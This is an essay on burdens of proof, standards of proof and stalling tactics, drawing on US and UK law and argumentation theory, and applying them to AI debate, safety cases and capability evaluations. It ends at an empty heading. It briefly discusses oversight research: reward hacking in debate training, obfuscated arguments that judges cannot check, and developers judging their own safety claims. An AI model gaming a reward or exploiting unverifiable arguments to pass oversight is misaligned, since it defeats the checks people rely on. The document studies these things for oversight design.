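# Who must prove what in AI debate, safety cases and capability evaluations

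## What does a burden of proof decide?

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when a dispute ends without an answer. Courts need such rules because a judge has to give a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive. Anyone who must act on a claim that nobody can fully check has the same need, and claims about artificial intelligence are often of this kind. A developer may say that a new model is safe to release, or a model may produce a solution too long for any person to verify. Someone who knows less than the developer or the model then has to accept or reject the claim. Debate, safety cases and capability evaluations are meant to help that person, and each contains a burden of proof, whether or not its designers intended one.

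Here, the proponent is the side that advances a claim, and the challenger is the side that disputes it. People use the phrase "burden of proof" for several rules that can vary separately.

### Five settings in one dispute

Suppose a bank customer in the United States finds a debit-card payment to a shop on her statement and says she never made it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, govern the dispute, and *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the steps. The bank claims that she authorised the payment, so the bank is the proponent and the customer is the challenger.

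The customer must first notify the bank, and her notice must arrive within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. It must identify her and her account and explain why she suspects an error, giving the type, date and amount as far as she can. This requirement is a *burden of production*, the duty to provide enough evidence or detail before anyone has to consider a point. The burden here is light, and the bank may not delay its inquiry until she files a police report or contacts the shop.

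After that the bank bears the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince the decision-maker. It has to establish that she authorised the payment, and she does not have to disprove it. Oddly, the bank is also the first to judge whether it has succeeded, so Benton suggests that compliance staff recheck a sample of denied claims.

The *standard of proof* is separate from the burden and sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. American civil courts typically apply "preponderance of the evidence", and criminal courts "proof beyond a reasonable doubt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes theorists who read the civil standard as a probability above 0.5 and the criminal one as a probability above, say, 0.95. Courts have mostly declined to give numbers.

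If the bank cannot show authorisation, the payment counts as unauthorised and the bank must correct it, less whatever share the law's liability limits leave with the customer. That is the *default outcome*, the result that follows if nobody proves anything by the end. The *interim rule* covers the time before the end. The bank has ten business days to investigate. For a card payment in a shop it can take up to 90 calendar days, but only if it provisionally credits the account and lets the customer spend the money in the meantime. (It may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing that an unauthorised transfer took place.)

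A legislator could alter any one of these rules and keep the rest of the procedure:

| Setting | A change to this setting |
|---|---|
| Burden of production | The customer must attach a police report before the bank opens an inquiry. |
| Burden of persuasion | The customer must prove that she did not authorise the payment. |
| Standard of proof | The bank must prove authorisation beyond a reasonable doubt. |
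| Default outcome | A bank that cannot prove authorisation refunds half the payment. |
| Interim rule | The customer waits for her money until the inquiry ends. |

The burden of persuasion and the default outcome can be only partly separated. The burden determines who loses, and the default outcome determines what the loser forfeits. Legislators can change what is forfeited without moving the burden, as with the half refund, but moving the burden always changes who forfeits it.

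Actual rules do differ in just one or two of these respects. When a British landlord wants to keep part of a tenant's deposit, the landlord must prove the claim because the money is the tenant's until then, as the Deposit Protection Service's *Common dispute misconceptions* explains. But if the dispute is over unpaid rent, the tenant must prove payment, according to mydeposits' *An adjudicator's glossary of terms* (2021). The burden of persuasion moves to the tenant, while the standard remains the balance of probabilities. The interim rule also varies. nidirect's *Sorting out disputes*, Northern Ireland's official guidance, describes schemes that hold the deposit from the start and others in which the landlord holds it and hands over the disputed part once the tenant objects. If a tenant under the second kind of scheme goes to court instead, the landlord holds the money until judgment.

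### How sure is sure enough?

A standard of proof can look like a matter of taste. There is a simple argument that ties it to the cost of mistakes.

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the claim is true. Anyone who accepts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C(false acceptance). Anyone who rejects it is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(false rejection). Accepting is the cheaper course when

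(1 − p) × C(false acceptance) < p × C(false rejection).

Adding p × C(false acceptance) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)].

If releasing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold for accepting a claim that a system is safe is a probability of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. When the probability p that the claim is true is 0.85, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, against 0.85 for rejecting it, so the decision-maker should reject the claim even though it is probably true. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.45 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting, so the decision-maker should accept. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which is the civil standard of proof.

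Versions of this argument go back at least to the legal scholar John Kaplan in 1968. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies it to criminal verdicts. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ratio echoes William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

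Critics object that the argument counts only the harm done by mistakes and ignores the good done by correct decisions. Günther answers that, as a matter of retributive justice, a correct conviction and a correct acquittal are equally good, so both can be given a value of zero. That answer may suit a criminal court, but it doesn't suit AI well, because releasing a safe and useful system does more good than correctly withholding a dangerous one. Günther's more general formula handles the objection better. It reduces to the threshold above if the harm of each mistake is measured by how much worse it is than the correct decision would have been in the same circumstances. The harm of wrongly withholding a safe system then includes the benefits its users went without.

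The mix of errors a threshold produces depends on the mix of cases. Another common misreading, which *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) corrects, is that a threshold of 0.9 will produce nine wrongful rejections for every wrongful acceptance. If a hundred claims each have a probability of 0.95, a decision-maker with this threshold accepts them all and can expect five wrongful acceptances and no wrongful rejections.

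The formula also bears on who should carry the burden of proof. If the disputed claim is instead "this system is dangerous" and the losses stay the same, wrongly accepting it has a loss of 1 and wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 9, so the threshold falls to 0.1. A decision-maker who already has a probability therefore makes the same decision whether the claim is that the system is safe or that it is dangerous. A law that requires a regulator to show danger on the balance of probabilities can change the decision, because it sets the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

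Decision-makers rarely start with a probability, though. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of trials, assumes that a court cannot search for evidence and has to wait for what the parties present. On this view, a burden of proof decides which side must produce the evidence, and that side loses if none appears. The burden also breaks ties, so a plaintiff who bears it loses if the claim is exactly 50 percent likely to be true. In certain claims for injury and black-lung benefits, the US Department of Labor once applied a "true doubt" rule, under which the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich*, O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that this in essence shifted the burden of persuasion to the party opposing the claim.

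### Three ways of overseeing AI

In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict determines their reward in training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Alice that defends its work, a system called Bob that looks for flaws, and a human who judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on mathematics problems to play both the proponent, which they call the generator, and the challenger, which they call the critic. A smaller model judged each solution by voting eight times, and the two roles split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Debate is meant to expose flaws by rewarding the system that finds them. The main theoretical obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument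 whose flaw neither debater can locate.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer makes the claim, typically before a major decision such as a release, and an independent third party reviews the case. The company then decides or, where the law provides for one, a regulator does. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers treat the safety case as a justification to be written once the system exists, whereas safety engineers start it at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The timing matters for the burden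 of proof, because a reviewer who first sees the argument just before release is objecting when a delay would hurt the developer most.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. The developer usually wants to claim that it can't. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build that claim out of narrower ones, each with its own evidence, so a capability evaluation can serve as one part of a safety case. An evaluation can also mean that the developer doesn't have to write a safety case. Anthropic had committed to making an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a certain threshold of skill at AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, with a caveat about how confidently anyone could rule that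 out. Anthropic wrote the policy, made the claim and ruled on it. A challenger has a formal role in such a process only if the developer or the law creates one.

Later that month Anthropic revised the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had pledged to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and that it now allows itself more flexible responses. This changed the default outcome, since a failure to establish safety no longer requires Anthropic to stop training.

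### Two ways to stall

Stalling means winning by prolonging a dispute instead of by being right. Which side can do it depends mostly on the interim rule.

A challenger can stall when the proponent may not proceed until a dispute is settled. If a developer may not release a model until it has answered every objection, the challenger can delay the release by raising more objections, even weak ones. An objection that takes a minute to write may take weeks of experiments to answer. A proponent can also stall, if the activity may continue until somebody proves it harmful. When the model is already on sale, every call for further study and every dispute over test methods gives the developer more time to sell it. Meanwhile, the challenger has to prove harm with evidence that may be stored on the developer's own computers.

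Either side of a disputed card payment could gain from delay. If banks owed no provisional credit and faced no deadline, a bank could keep the customer's money for as long as it chose to investigate. The credit removes most of that advantage, but it gives the customer a reason to prolong the dispute, since she now has the money and could keep raising the same complaint. Regulation E largely prevents this too, because once the bank has investigated properly, a customer who merely reasserts the error generally triggers no new duty. Northern Ireland's deposit schemes set similar limits. The adjudicator has 20 working days to decide, and a party who wants a review must ask within ten and point to a mistake of law or to evidence that the adjudicator overlooked. A tenant who goes to court under an insurance scheme has less protection, because the landlord holds the deposit throughout the proceedings,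 which nidirect warns can take a long time.

Without a deadline, the default outcome never takes effect and the interim rule becomes the result in practice, so a party that prefers the interim rule can gain by stalling. If there is a deadline, the side that the default favours can try to stall until it passes. A deadline therefore helps only if the default goes against the party that might otherwise gain from delay.

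Each of these remedies can also shut out somebody who is right. A customer who first reads her statement on day 61 may well be a victim of theft. In AI there is already pressure to move quickly, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a faster pace leads to less scrutiny of the systems under review. A rule that only hurries reviewers would make that worse. It is harder to find a combination of the five settings that removes the advantage of stalling without silencing sound objections.

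## How do courts divide the burden and stop a party from stalling?

Courts seldom put the whole burden of proof on one side. They can require one party to produce evidence on a point while the other still has to persuade the judge or jury, and the duty to produce evidence can shift from one party to the other during a case. American employment discrimination law has worked this way since 1973, when the Supreme Court decided *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a suit by a Black mechanic whom an aircraft manufacturer had refused to rehire.

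### A discrimination case in three steps

Employers rarely admit to an illegal motive, so a worker usually has to prove it from circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court explained what each side must do in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). Burdine worked for a state agency and applied to become director of her project. The agency left the post open for six months and then gave it to a man from another division. While cutting staff, the agency's head also dismissed her and two colleagues and kept a man as the office's only professional employee. She sued for sex discrimination.

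She first had to establish a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to create a presumption in her favour. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, a rejected applicant does this by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer turned him down, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. Courts adapt the list to other kinds of discrimination. The burden is light, but meeting it rules out the most common innocent explanations for a rejection. If the court believes the worker's evidence and the employer offers no explanation, the worker wins.

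The employer then has to give a lawful reason, but this is only a burden of production. The agency's head testified that the three people he dismissed did not work well together, and the agency did not have to convince the court that this was his real motive. It did have to put a "clear and reasonably specific" reason into evidence, because a lawyer's argument is not enough. Once an employer has done this, the presumption disappears.

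At the third step, the worker must persuade the court by a preponderance of the evidence that the employer discriminated on purpose. She can show that a discriminatory motive is more likely, or that the employer's explanation is not believable. The burden of persuasion is hers throughout. A federal appeals court had required the agency to prove its reason by a preponderance, and to prove that the people it hired or kept were better qualified than Burdine. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements.

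The appeals court had worried that employers would invent reasons. The Supreme Court answered that a specific reason gives the worker a definite claim to rebut, that the employer still has an incentive to support its reason with evidence, and that the worker can obtain documents from the employer and from the federal agency that investigates discrimination. Specificity matters because a worker can question colleagues about whether three people got along but can do little to test a reason like "business needs". But in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court may disbelieve the employer and still find that the worker has not proved discrimination.

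A small change in what an employee must show at the first step can decide a case. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* reports that the trial court required her to show additional "background circumstances" because she belonged to a majority group. She could not, and the court ruled for her employer without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) rejected the additional requirement. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have also questioned whether the three steps are still workable. But in January 2026 the Court turned down a petition to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity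 to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* (2026).

### Self-defence

Criminal courts split the burden when an accused person claims self-defence. In England and in American states generally, the accused has only a burden of production, which means pointing to some evidence that the force was defensive. The accused's own testimony or something a prosecution witness said may be enough. The prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond a reasonable doubt.

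If the accused had no burden of production, prosecutors would have to rule out self-defence, duress, insanity and every other excuse in every trial. If the accused had the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production, a jury that thought self-defence slightly less likely than not would have to convict. In *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits this, and let Ohio require a woman accused of murder to prove self-defence by a preponderance of the evidence. Ohio moved the burden to the prosecution only in 2019.

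The two arrangements put the harder work on opposite sides. In a discrimination case, the employer can answer the accusation with little effort, and the worker who made it has to overcome that answer. In a self-defence case, the accused can raise an objection with little effort, and the prosecution has to overcome it. The accused can't abuse this by raising unlimited objections, because the law recognises only certain defences and the accused normally has to raise them in one trial. Theorists of argumentation have built formal models of both arrangements.

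### Reasons for placing the burden on one side

Courts often start by placing the burden of proof on the party that wants to change something. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's education plan for their disabled son, and the governing statute did not specify who had to prove what. The Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion on the side seeking relief, here the parents. The rule is easy to apply, but it favours existing arrangements even when nobody has examined them. The result also depends on what counts as the existing arrangement. Under this rule, a company that wants to launch a product would bear the burden, but once the product is on sale, a regulator seeking a change would bear it.

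Access to evidence is a second ground for placing a burden, since the party that holds the proof can produce it most easily but may prefer not to. The parents had argued that the school had the experts and the records. The Court accepted that schools have this advantage but noted that the statute already gave parents a right to see the records and to obtain an independent evaluation. A court can therefore deal with unequal access either by moving the burden to the party with the evidence or by making that party share the evidence.

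A third ground is the relative harm of the two possible mistakes, which more often affects the standard of proof than who must meet it. American courts use a standard between the civil and criminal ones, "clear and convincing evidence", in cases such as deportation and the removal of parental rights. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) observes that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard, because they make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. If both harms grow by the same factor, their relative size does not change.

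Sometimes the party that would ordinarily have to prove a claim has no way to do so. Lawyers call this *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. Suppose a company holds a patent on a way of making a chemical, and a rival starts selling the same chemical. The company can analyse the product but may be unable to find out how the rival made it. A court can then presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise, or it can order the rival to disclose its process.

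American patent law applies the presumption only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rival used the process and the patent holder has made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out. These conditions protect honest manufacturers, who might otherwise have to reveal trade secrets whenever a competitor accused them. Both remedies depend on somebody having the answer, since moving the burden when neither side can obtain it only changes who loses.

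### Should a threshold depend on what it makes people do?

The formula for standards of proof treats the number and mix of cases as fixed. Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argues that this is a mistake when courts punish past conduct, because people know the standard in advance and adjust to it. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look bad in court. On this view, lawmakers should choose the threshold that best balances these two effects, regardless of whether the person in court probably did wrong. If the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and few harmless activities resemble it, weak evidence should be enough for liability. Courts should require strong evidence if the harm is slight and hard to deter and the rule might scare many people away from useful work.

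Under Kaplow's approach, demanding more proof can increase the number of mistaken findings of liability. Suppose 1,000 firms are considering a harmless practice that looks suspicious, and every firm that adopts it ends up in court. If courts require little proof, they wrongly hold a fifth of the firms that adopt the practice liable. That risk deters all but 100 firms, so courts make 20 mistakes. If courts require more proof, the error rate falls to a tenth, 500 firms adopt the practice, and courts make 50 mistakes. Requiring more proof may still be better, since 400 more firms are doing something useful.

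Kaplow treats licences and drug approvals separately. In those cases, the decision-maker chooses whether to allow future conduct, as a doctor chooses whether to operate, and has to weigh the size of the benefits and harms as well as their probability. This is much closer to the cost formula. Deciding whether to release an AI model is the same kind of decision, although a developer's expectations about the standard will also influence what it builds.

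Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reply that lawmakers could never collect the information Kaplow's thresholds need. They also argue that his thresholds measure only how strongly the evidence separates harmful acts from harmless ones, and leave out how common each kind of act is. The same evidence ought to convince a court less when the harmful act is rare. Finally, they point out that definitions of legal wrongs already take conduct into account. A negligence claim, for example, depends on what the defendant could have known and done beforehand.

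Kaplow concedes that the necessary data are not readily available, but he thinks that applying the preponderance rule properly would take much the same information. Allen and Stein's objection about definitions is harder to answer for ordinary lawsuits. If the law already weighed harms against benefits when defining the wrong, a court that weighs them again in the standard of proof may count them twice. This objection is weaker for licensing, which often involves no past wrong.

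Allen and Stein also doubt that courts work with numerical probabilities. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, and each allegation independently has a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so under a strict reading of the civil standard the defendant wins. Allen and Stein think a court should instead compare the two sides' stories and accept the more plausible one. But a judge who only compares stories can overlook how much doubt accumulates over a long argument. If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.6.

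### Stopping delay before trial

*The Trouble with Trial Time Limits* (Engstrom, 2018) reports that only 1.1 percent of federal civil filings in the United States reached trial in 2016. Most opportunities for delay therefore arise before trial, and most of the rules against delay apply then too.

A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and a party alleging fraud must describe the circumstances in detail. The Supreme Court tightened the general rule in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), partly because the cost of exchanging evidence can push a defendant to settle a weak claim. The plaintiffs accused telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete, but could show only that the companies had behaved alike. The rule can block honest claims, because victims of a secret agreement may need the other side's files to supply the details required before they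 can get those files.

**Summary judgment.** A judge can decide a case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. When one party asks for this, the other has to show its evidence and cannot just promise to find some later, though it can ask for more time if it explains why it cannot yet present the facts. This is hardest on claims about motive, because a worker's best evidence may be how the employer behaves when questioned in front of a jury. Employment Law Worldview notes that the petitioner in the 2026 challenge to *McDonnell Douglas*, who had lost at summary judgment, complained that the test denies employees their day in court.

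**Limits on discovery.** Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, is the main remedy for unequal access, but a rich party can easily use it to exhaust a poor one. Federal rules allow each side ten depositions (interviews under oath) of up to seven hours each, and 25 written questions per opposing party, unless the judge or the parties agree to a different number. Such caps mostly hurt the party that starts without the documents. In 2014 a rules committee considered lowering the deposition limit to five, each lasting up to six hours, but decided against it.

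Time limits can also be expensive. Engstrom cites a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that early case management by judges shortened lawsuits but significantly increased the hours lawyers worked. A party that stalls to use up its opponent's budget may therefore lose little under a time limit. Engstrom also suggests that lawyers treat a maximum as a target, so a lawyer who would have taken six depositions takes ten if the limit is ten.

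California courts must dismiss most civil suits that plaintiffs have not brought to trial within five years, though the state extended this by six months during the pandemic. The California Court of Appeal upheld such dismissals in a complex building-defect dispute filed in 2016 because the plaintiffs had not pursued it with reasonable diligence. The deadline stops plaintiffs from keeping a suit pending indefinitely, but it also gives defendants a reason to welcome delay.

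Teresa Randolph sued her former employer for discrimination, and the court set a trial date that fell after the deadline for trial. Proskauer's *Randolph v. Trustees of the Cal. State Univ* (2026) reports that the court dismissed her case. She was responsible for objecting to the date, and the employer's failure to object did not count as agreement to an extension. The employer benefited from the late date and had no duty to point it out. A fairer rule would require both sides to point out such a date when they learn of it, or would exclude delays caused by the court from the time limit.

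### Putting the trial on a clock

Engstrom traces timed trials to 1977, in the SCM Corporation's antitrust suit against Xerox. After a summer of testimony and 12,322 pages of transcript, SCM had called only two of its more than thirty principal witnesses. Judge Jon Newman gave SCM six months to present its evidence, 50% more than its lawyers' highest estimate, and was willing to extend the limit for unforeseen hardship. Federal rules have expressly allowed such limits since 1993. Some later limits were much tighter. In one inheritance dispute, a Texas judge gave the defendant 21 minutes.

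A fixed allowance discourages stalling because each side spends its own time. But the court has to decide whose time is running, and Engstrom shows that lawyers can exploit any method of counting:

| Who pays for the time | How the other side can exploit it |
|---|---|
| The party that called the witness pays for everything, including cross-examination. | It can cross-examine at length. |
| The party asking the questions also pays for objections. | It can object constantly. |
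| Each side pays for its own questions and objections. | Its witnesses can give slow, rambling answers. |
| Each side pays for its own questions, and whoever loses an objection pays for that. | It can argue about who lost when the ruling is mixed. |

Engstrom's most striking example was the case of Julia Bertoli, a teenager hit by a car on a crossing in Sebastopol, California. Bertoli's lawyer said that the defendants had made 1,992 objections and that objections and conferences had used up about 16 hours of her side's time. The appeal was still pending when Engstrom wrote. Later that year, in *Julia Anna Bertoli v. City of Sebastopol* (2018), the California Court of Appeal was not persuaded and upheld the judgment. The lawyer had supplied a chart of 114 conferences. By his own figures, the conferences over objections that the judge overruled had taken 110 identifiable minutes, about 2.3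 percent of Bertoli's 78.5 hours. The court blamed his poor preparation for most of the lost time.

The 2.3 percent figure covers only conferences, not the shorter objections that the judge dealt with in open court. Still, the ruling shows how hard it is to identify stalling by counting objections. Many of the objections were sound, and some conferences took place because her lawyer had introduced new exhibits without warning.

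Strict time limits have harmed people with serious claims. In a Louisiana injury case that Engstrom describes, the judge refused to let the injured woman's husband testify because time was short, then rejected his claim because he had not testified. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages. In a Hawaii custody dispute, a three-hour limit cut off a mother's testimony before she could fully describe the violence she alleged. The state's supreme court reversed the result in 2014. Engstrom argues that equal time can also be unfair, because the side with the burden of persuasion usually needs more evidence.

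Nathaniel Gorton, a federal judge who sets time limits, disagrees with Engstrom's criticism. In the Civil Jury Project's *Time Limits in Civil Jury Trials*, he writes that he has never had to stop a lawyer mid-examination and that lawyers adapt once they know the rules. That is one judge's experience, but the worst cases are also the most likely to be appealed and noticed by scholars. National figures don't settle the question either. Federal civil trials lasting twenty days or more fell from 108 in 1980 to 13 in 2016, and Engstrom thinks time limits may explain part of the drop, but trials of every length were becoming rarer.

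The best safeguard is probably to give more time only to a party that can say exactly how it would use it. In one trial, General Motors spent most of its time on cross-examination and had 79 minutes left for four witnesses. The appeals court criticised the trial judge's rigidity but let the verdict against the company stand, because General Motors had not explained what further evidence it would have presented. An honest party can usually explain this, but one that only wants delay will struggle to name a witness who matters. The safeguard is less useful to a party that needs the time to find out what a hostile witness knows.

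### Costs, repeat litigants and final judgments

English courts generally order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs. American parties usually pay their own lawyers, but a federal judge can order a lawyer who has "unreasonably and vexatiously" prolonged a case to pay the resulting expenses personally. The English rule makes weak arguments expensive, but it also discourages people with little money from pursuing good but uncertain claims.

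Discrimination law treats the two sides' legal fees differently. A worker who wins can normally recover legal fees from the employer. Under *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978), an employer that wins can recover its fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. Workers can therefore afford to bring uncertain claims, though an employer that defeats a weak but non-frivolous claim still has to pay its own lawyers.

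**Vexatious-litigant orders.** In California, a person who loses at least five lawsuits in seven years while acting without a lawyer can be declared a vexatious litigant. A judge may then require that person to get permission before filing another suit, and will grant it only if the claim appears to have merit and is not meant to harass or delay. The order doesn't affect anyone else's access to the courts, but the person it covers must pass this extra test even when a new claim is genuine. The five-lawsuit rule also does not cover wealthy litigants who stall through their lawyers.

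**Finality.** Once a judgment is final, the losing party generally cannot sue the same opponent again over the same claim, even with better arguments. A party that finds new evidence has at most a year after the judgment to ask a federal court to reopen a civil case on that ground, and must show that it could not have found the evidence in time with reasonable diligence. Criminal courts apply finality more strictly to prosecutors than to defendants, because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. American prosecutors cannot retry a person whom a jury has acquitted, however strong the new evidence, but a convicted person can appeal and in some circumstances can reopen the case years later.

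## When does a question oblige the other side to answer?

Courts can limit objections because the law sets out which defences exist and when a party must raise them. Most other disputes have no such rules, so a challenger can always ask one more question. Argumentation theorists, who study how people should resolve disagreements by giving reasons, have tried to work out which questions the other side must answer.

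### Presumption and assertion

Theorists usually begin with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. His *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836) describes a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a claim with a presumption in its favour stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. Whately thought that every existing institution had a presumption in its favour, because change is not good in itself. A critic has to show that something better is possible, and not just that the present arrangement is inconvenient. The presumption doesn't mean that an existing institution is likely to be good, just as courts presume that prisoners are innocent without supposing that most of them are.

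*The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (Walton and Godden, 2005) describes another widely accepted rule, that whoever asserts something must defend it or withdraw it. This can conflict with Whately's rule. Someone who says that an old law works well has made an assertion, but on Whately's view they need not argue for it until a critic attacks the law. Presumptions can also conflict with each other. A person who wants to abolish a restriction can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show why it is needed. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) criticizes Whately for leaving the choice between competing presumptions to common sense.

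The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick raised a more basic objection in 1884. A court can enforce a presumption, but nobody has the authority to impose one in ordinary conversation. Someone who refuses to prove a claim there suffers no penalty except that the audience may remain unconvinced. A burden of proof therefore needs a judge, a regulator or somebody else who can declare a loser.

Whately noticed that a presumption can also mislead the people who rely on it. Someone who has always taken a religion for granted may never have asked what supports it. When critics appear, he tries to answer every objection and thinks he must give up his belief if he fails to answer one. Whately thought this was a mistake, because even a true claim with excellent evidence can face objections that are hard to answer. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (space completely full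 of matter) and objections to a vacuum, though one of them must be true. Objections are less likely to stall a judge who remembers this, because even many unanswered objections are not enough to defeat a claim. But the judge still needs a way to tell which objections matter.

### Does a question need evidence behind it?

Many everyday arguments follow standard patterns called argumentation schemes. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, an expert says something about her own field and the listener concludes that it is probably true. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing it. For expert opinion, the questions are whether the expert is credible, whether the claim lies in her field, whether her words imply it, whether she is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether there is evidence for the claim.

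Theorists disagree about what happens when somebody asks one of these questions. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) sets out the two main positions. On the *shifting burden* theory, the question alone defeats the argument until the proponent answers it. On the *backup evidence* theory, the question has no effect until the challenger supports it with evidence.

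A party that wants to stall can exploit either theory. A challenger who needs no evidence to demand an answer can ask whether the expert has ever taken a bribe, and no expert can prove that she never has. But requiring evidence for every question lets a proponent avoid scrutiny by keeping the evidence to itself.

Walton and Godden propose a compromise in which the proponent has to answer a critical question but does not have to prove that the answer is good enough. A challenger who is still dissatisfied must show what is wrong with the answer, so the challenger eventually has to contribute some evidence too. This stops the challenger from saying "not good enough" forever, but not from switching to a different question. It also lets the proponent give evasive answers when only the proponent knows the facts.

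### One expert, three kinds of premise

Gordon and colleagues think each theory is right about some questions. Their model, Carneades, which they also built as a computer program, sorts an argument's premises into three types by who has to produce evidence. Suppose a town council wants to send a parade across an old footbridge, and argues that the bridge will hold because an engineer named Rao says so.

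| Part of the argument | Type of premise | Who must produce evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Rao is an expert on bridges. Rao says the bridge will hold. | Ordinary premise | The council, even if nobody asks |
| Rao is a credible expert. Her opinion rests on evidence. | Assumption | The council, but only after somebody asks |
| Rao is unreliable. Other experts disagree with her. | Exception | Whoever raises it against the council |

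If the council only mentions Rao's name, its argument fails even before anyone objects, because nothing yet supports the ordinary premises. Once the council produces her engineering licence and signed report, the argument succeeds. If a resident then asks what the report is based on, the question alone defeats the argument again until the council produces the measurements Rao took under the bridge.

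The resident next asks whether Rao is reliable. This time the argument holds, because unreliability is an exception and the resident has offered no evidence of it. If he finds that Rao once approved a bridge that collapsed a month later, the argument fails unless the council can rebut the new evidence, perhaps by showing that a lorry hit the bridge.

The classification is a policy choice. Gordon and colleagues treat reliability as an exception because it is easier to find one bad report than to prove that there has never been one. They apply the access-to-evidence principle, which courts also use. The same principle could support the opposite choice if the council kept all of Rao's earlier reports secret.

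Exceptions stop a challenger from delaying a decision with unsupported accusations. Assumptions give less protection, because each answer can introduce new assumptions to question. If a technician took the measurements, the resident can ask about the technician, and then about whoever calibrated the instruments. In Carneades, deciding to accept a statement settles it, but the model has no rule for when to decide. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left the rules for taking turns and ending the dialogue to the designers of particular procedures.

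### The tactical burden

A party may need to produce more evidence even when no rule requires it. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, call this the *tactical burden*. A party has this burden when it would probably lose if the dispute ended now.

Suppose a man sues a woman for breaking a contract and brings two witnesses who say that she accepted his offer. By law, he has the burden of persuasion on that point. But if she says nothing, the court will probably believe the witnesses, so she has a tactical burden to answer them. If she shows that both witnesses were abroad that day, the tactical burden moves to him. It can move back and forth many times, but the burden of persuasion stays with him. Prakken and Sartor think that lawyers who describe the burden of production as shifting back and forth are really describing the tactical burden.

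The man must remove the court's doubts about her acceptance, while she only has to create some. If she claims instead that she was insane when she accepted, creating doubt is no longer enough, because she has the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. Most defendants who claim self-defence in a criminal trial have only the burden of production.

Prakken and Sartor represent this as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The opponent can block an argument with an equally strong counterargument, but the proponent needs a stronger argument to defeat that counterargument and restore the original. The proponent's claim succeeds if they can leave the opponent without a reply in every line of attack. The woman must prove insanity but needs only to cast doubt on her acceptance, so the players must be able to swap roles from one issue to another.

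Under the tactical burden, a proponent has a reason to leave weak objections unanswered, even a hundred of them, if they would not change the judge's mind. But neither side knows for certain what the judge thinks. When the judge is unpredictable, even a bad objection is worth answering, which helps a challenger who wants to use up the proponent's time.

### Who wins when doubt remains?

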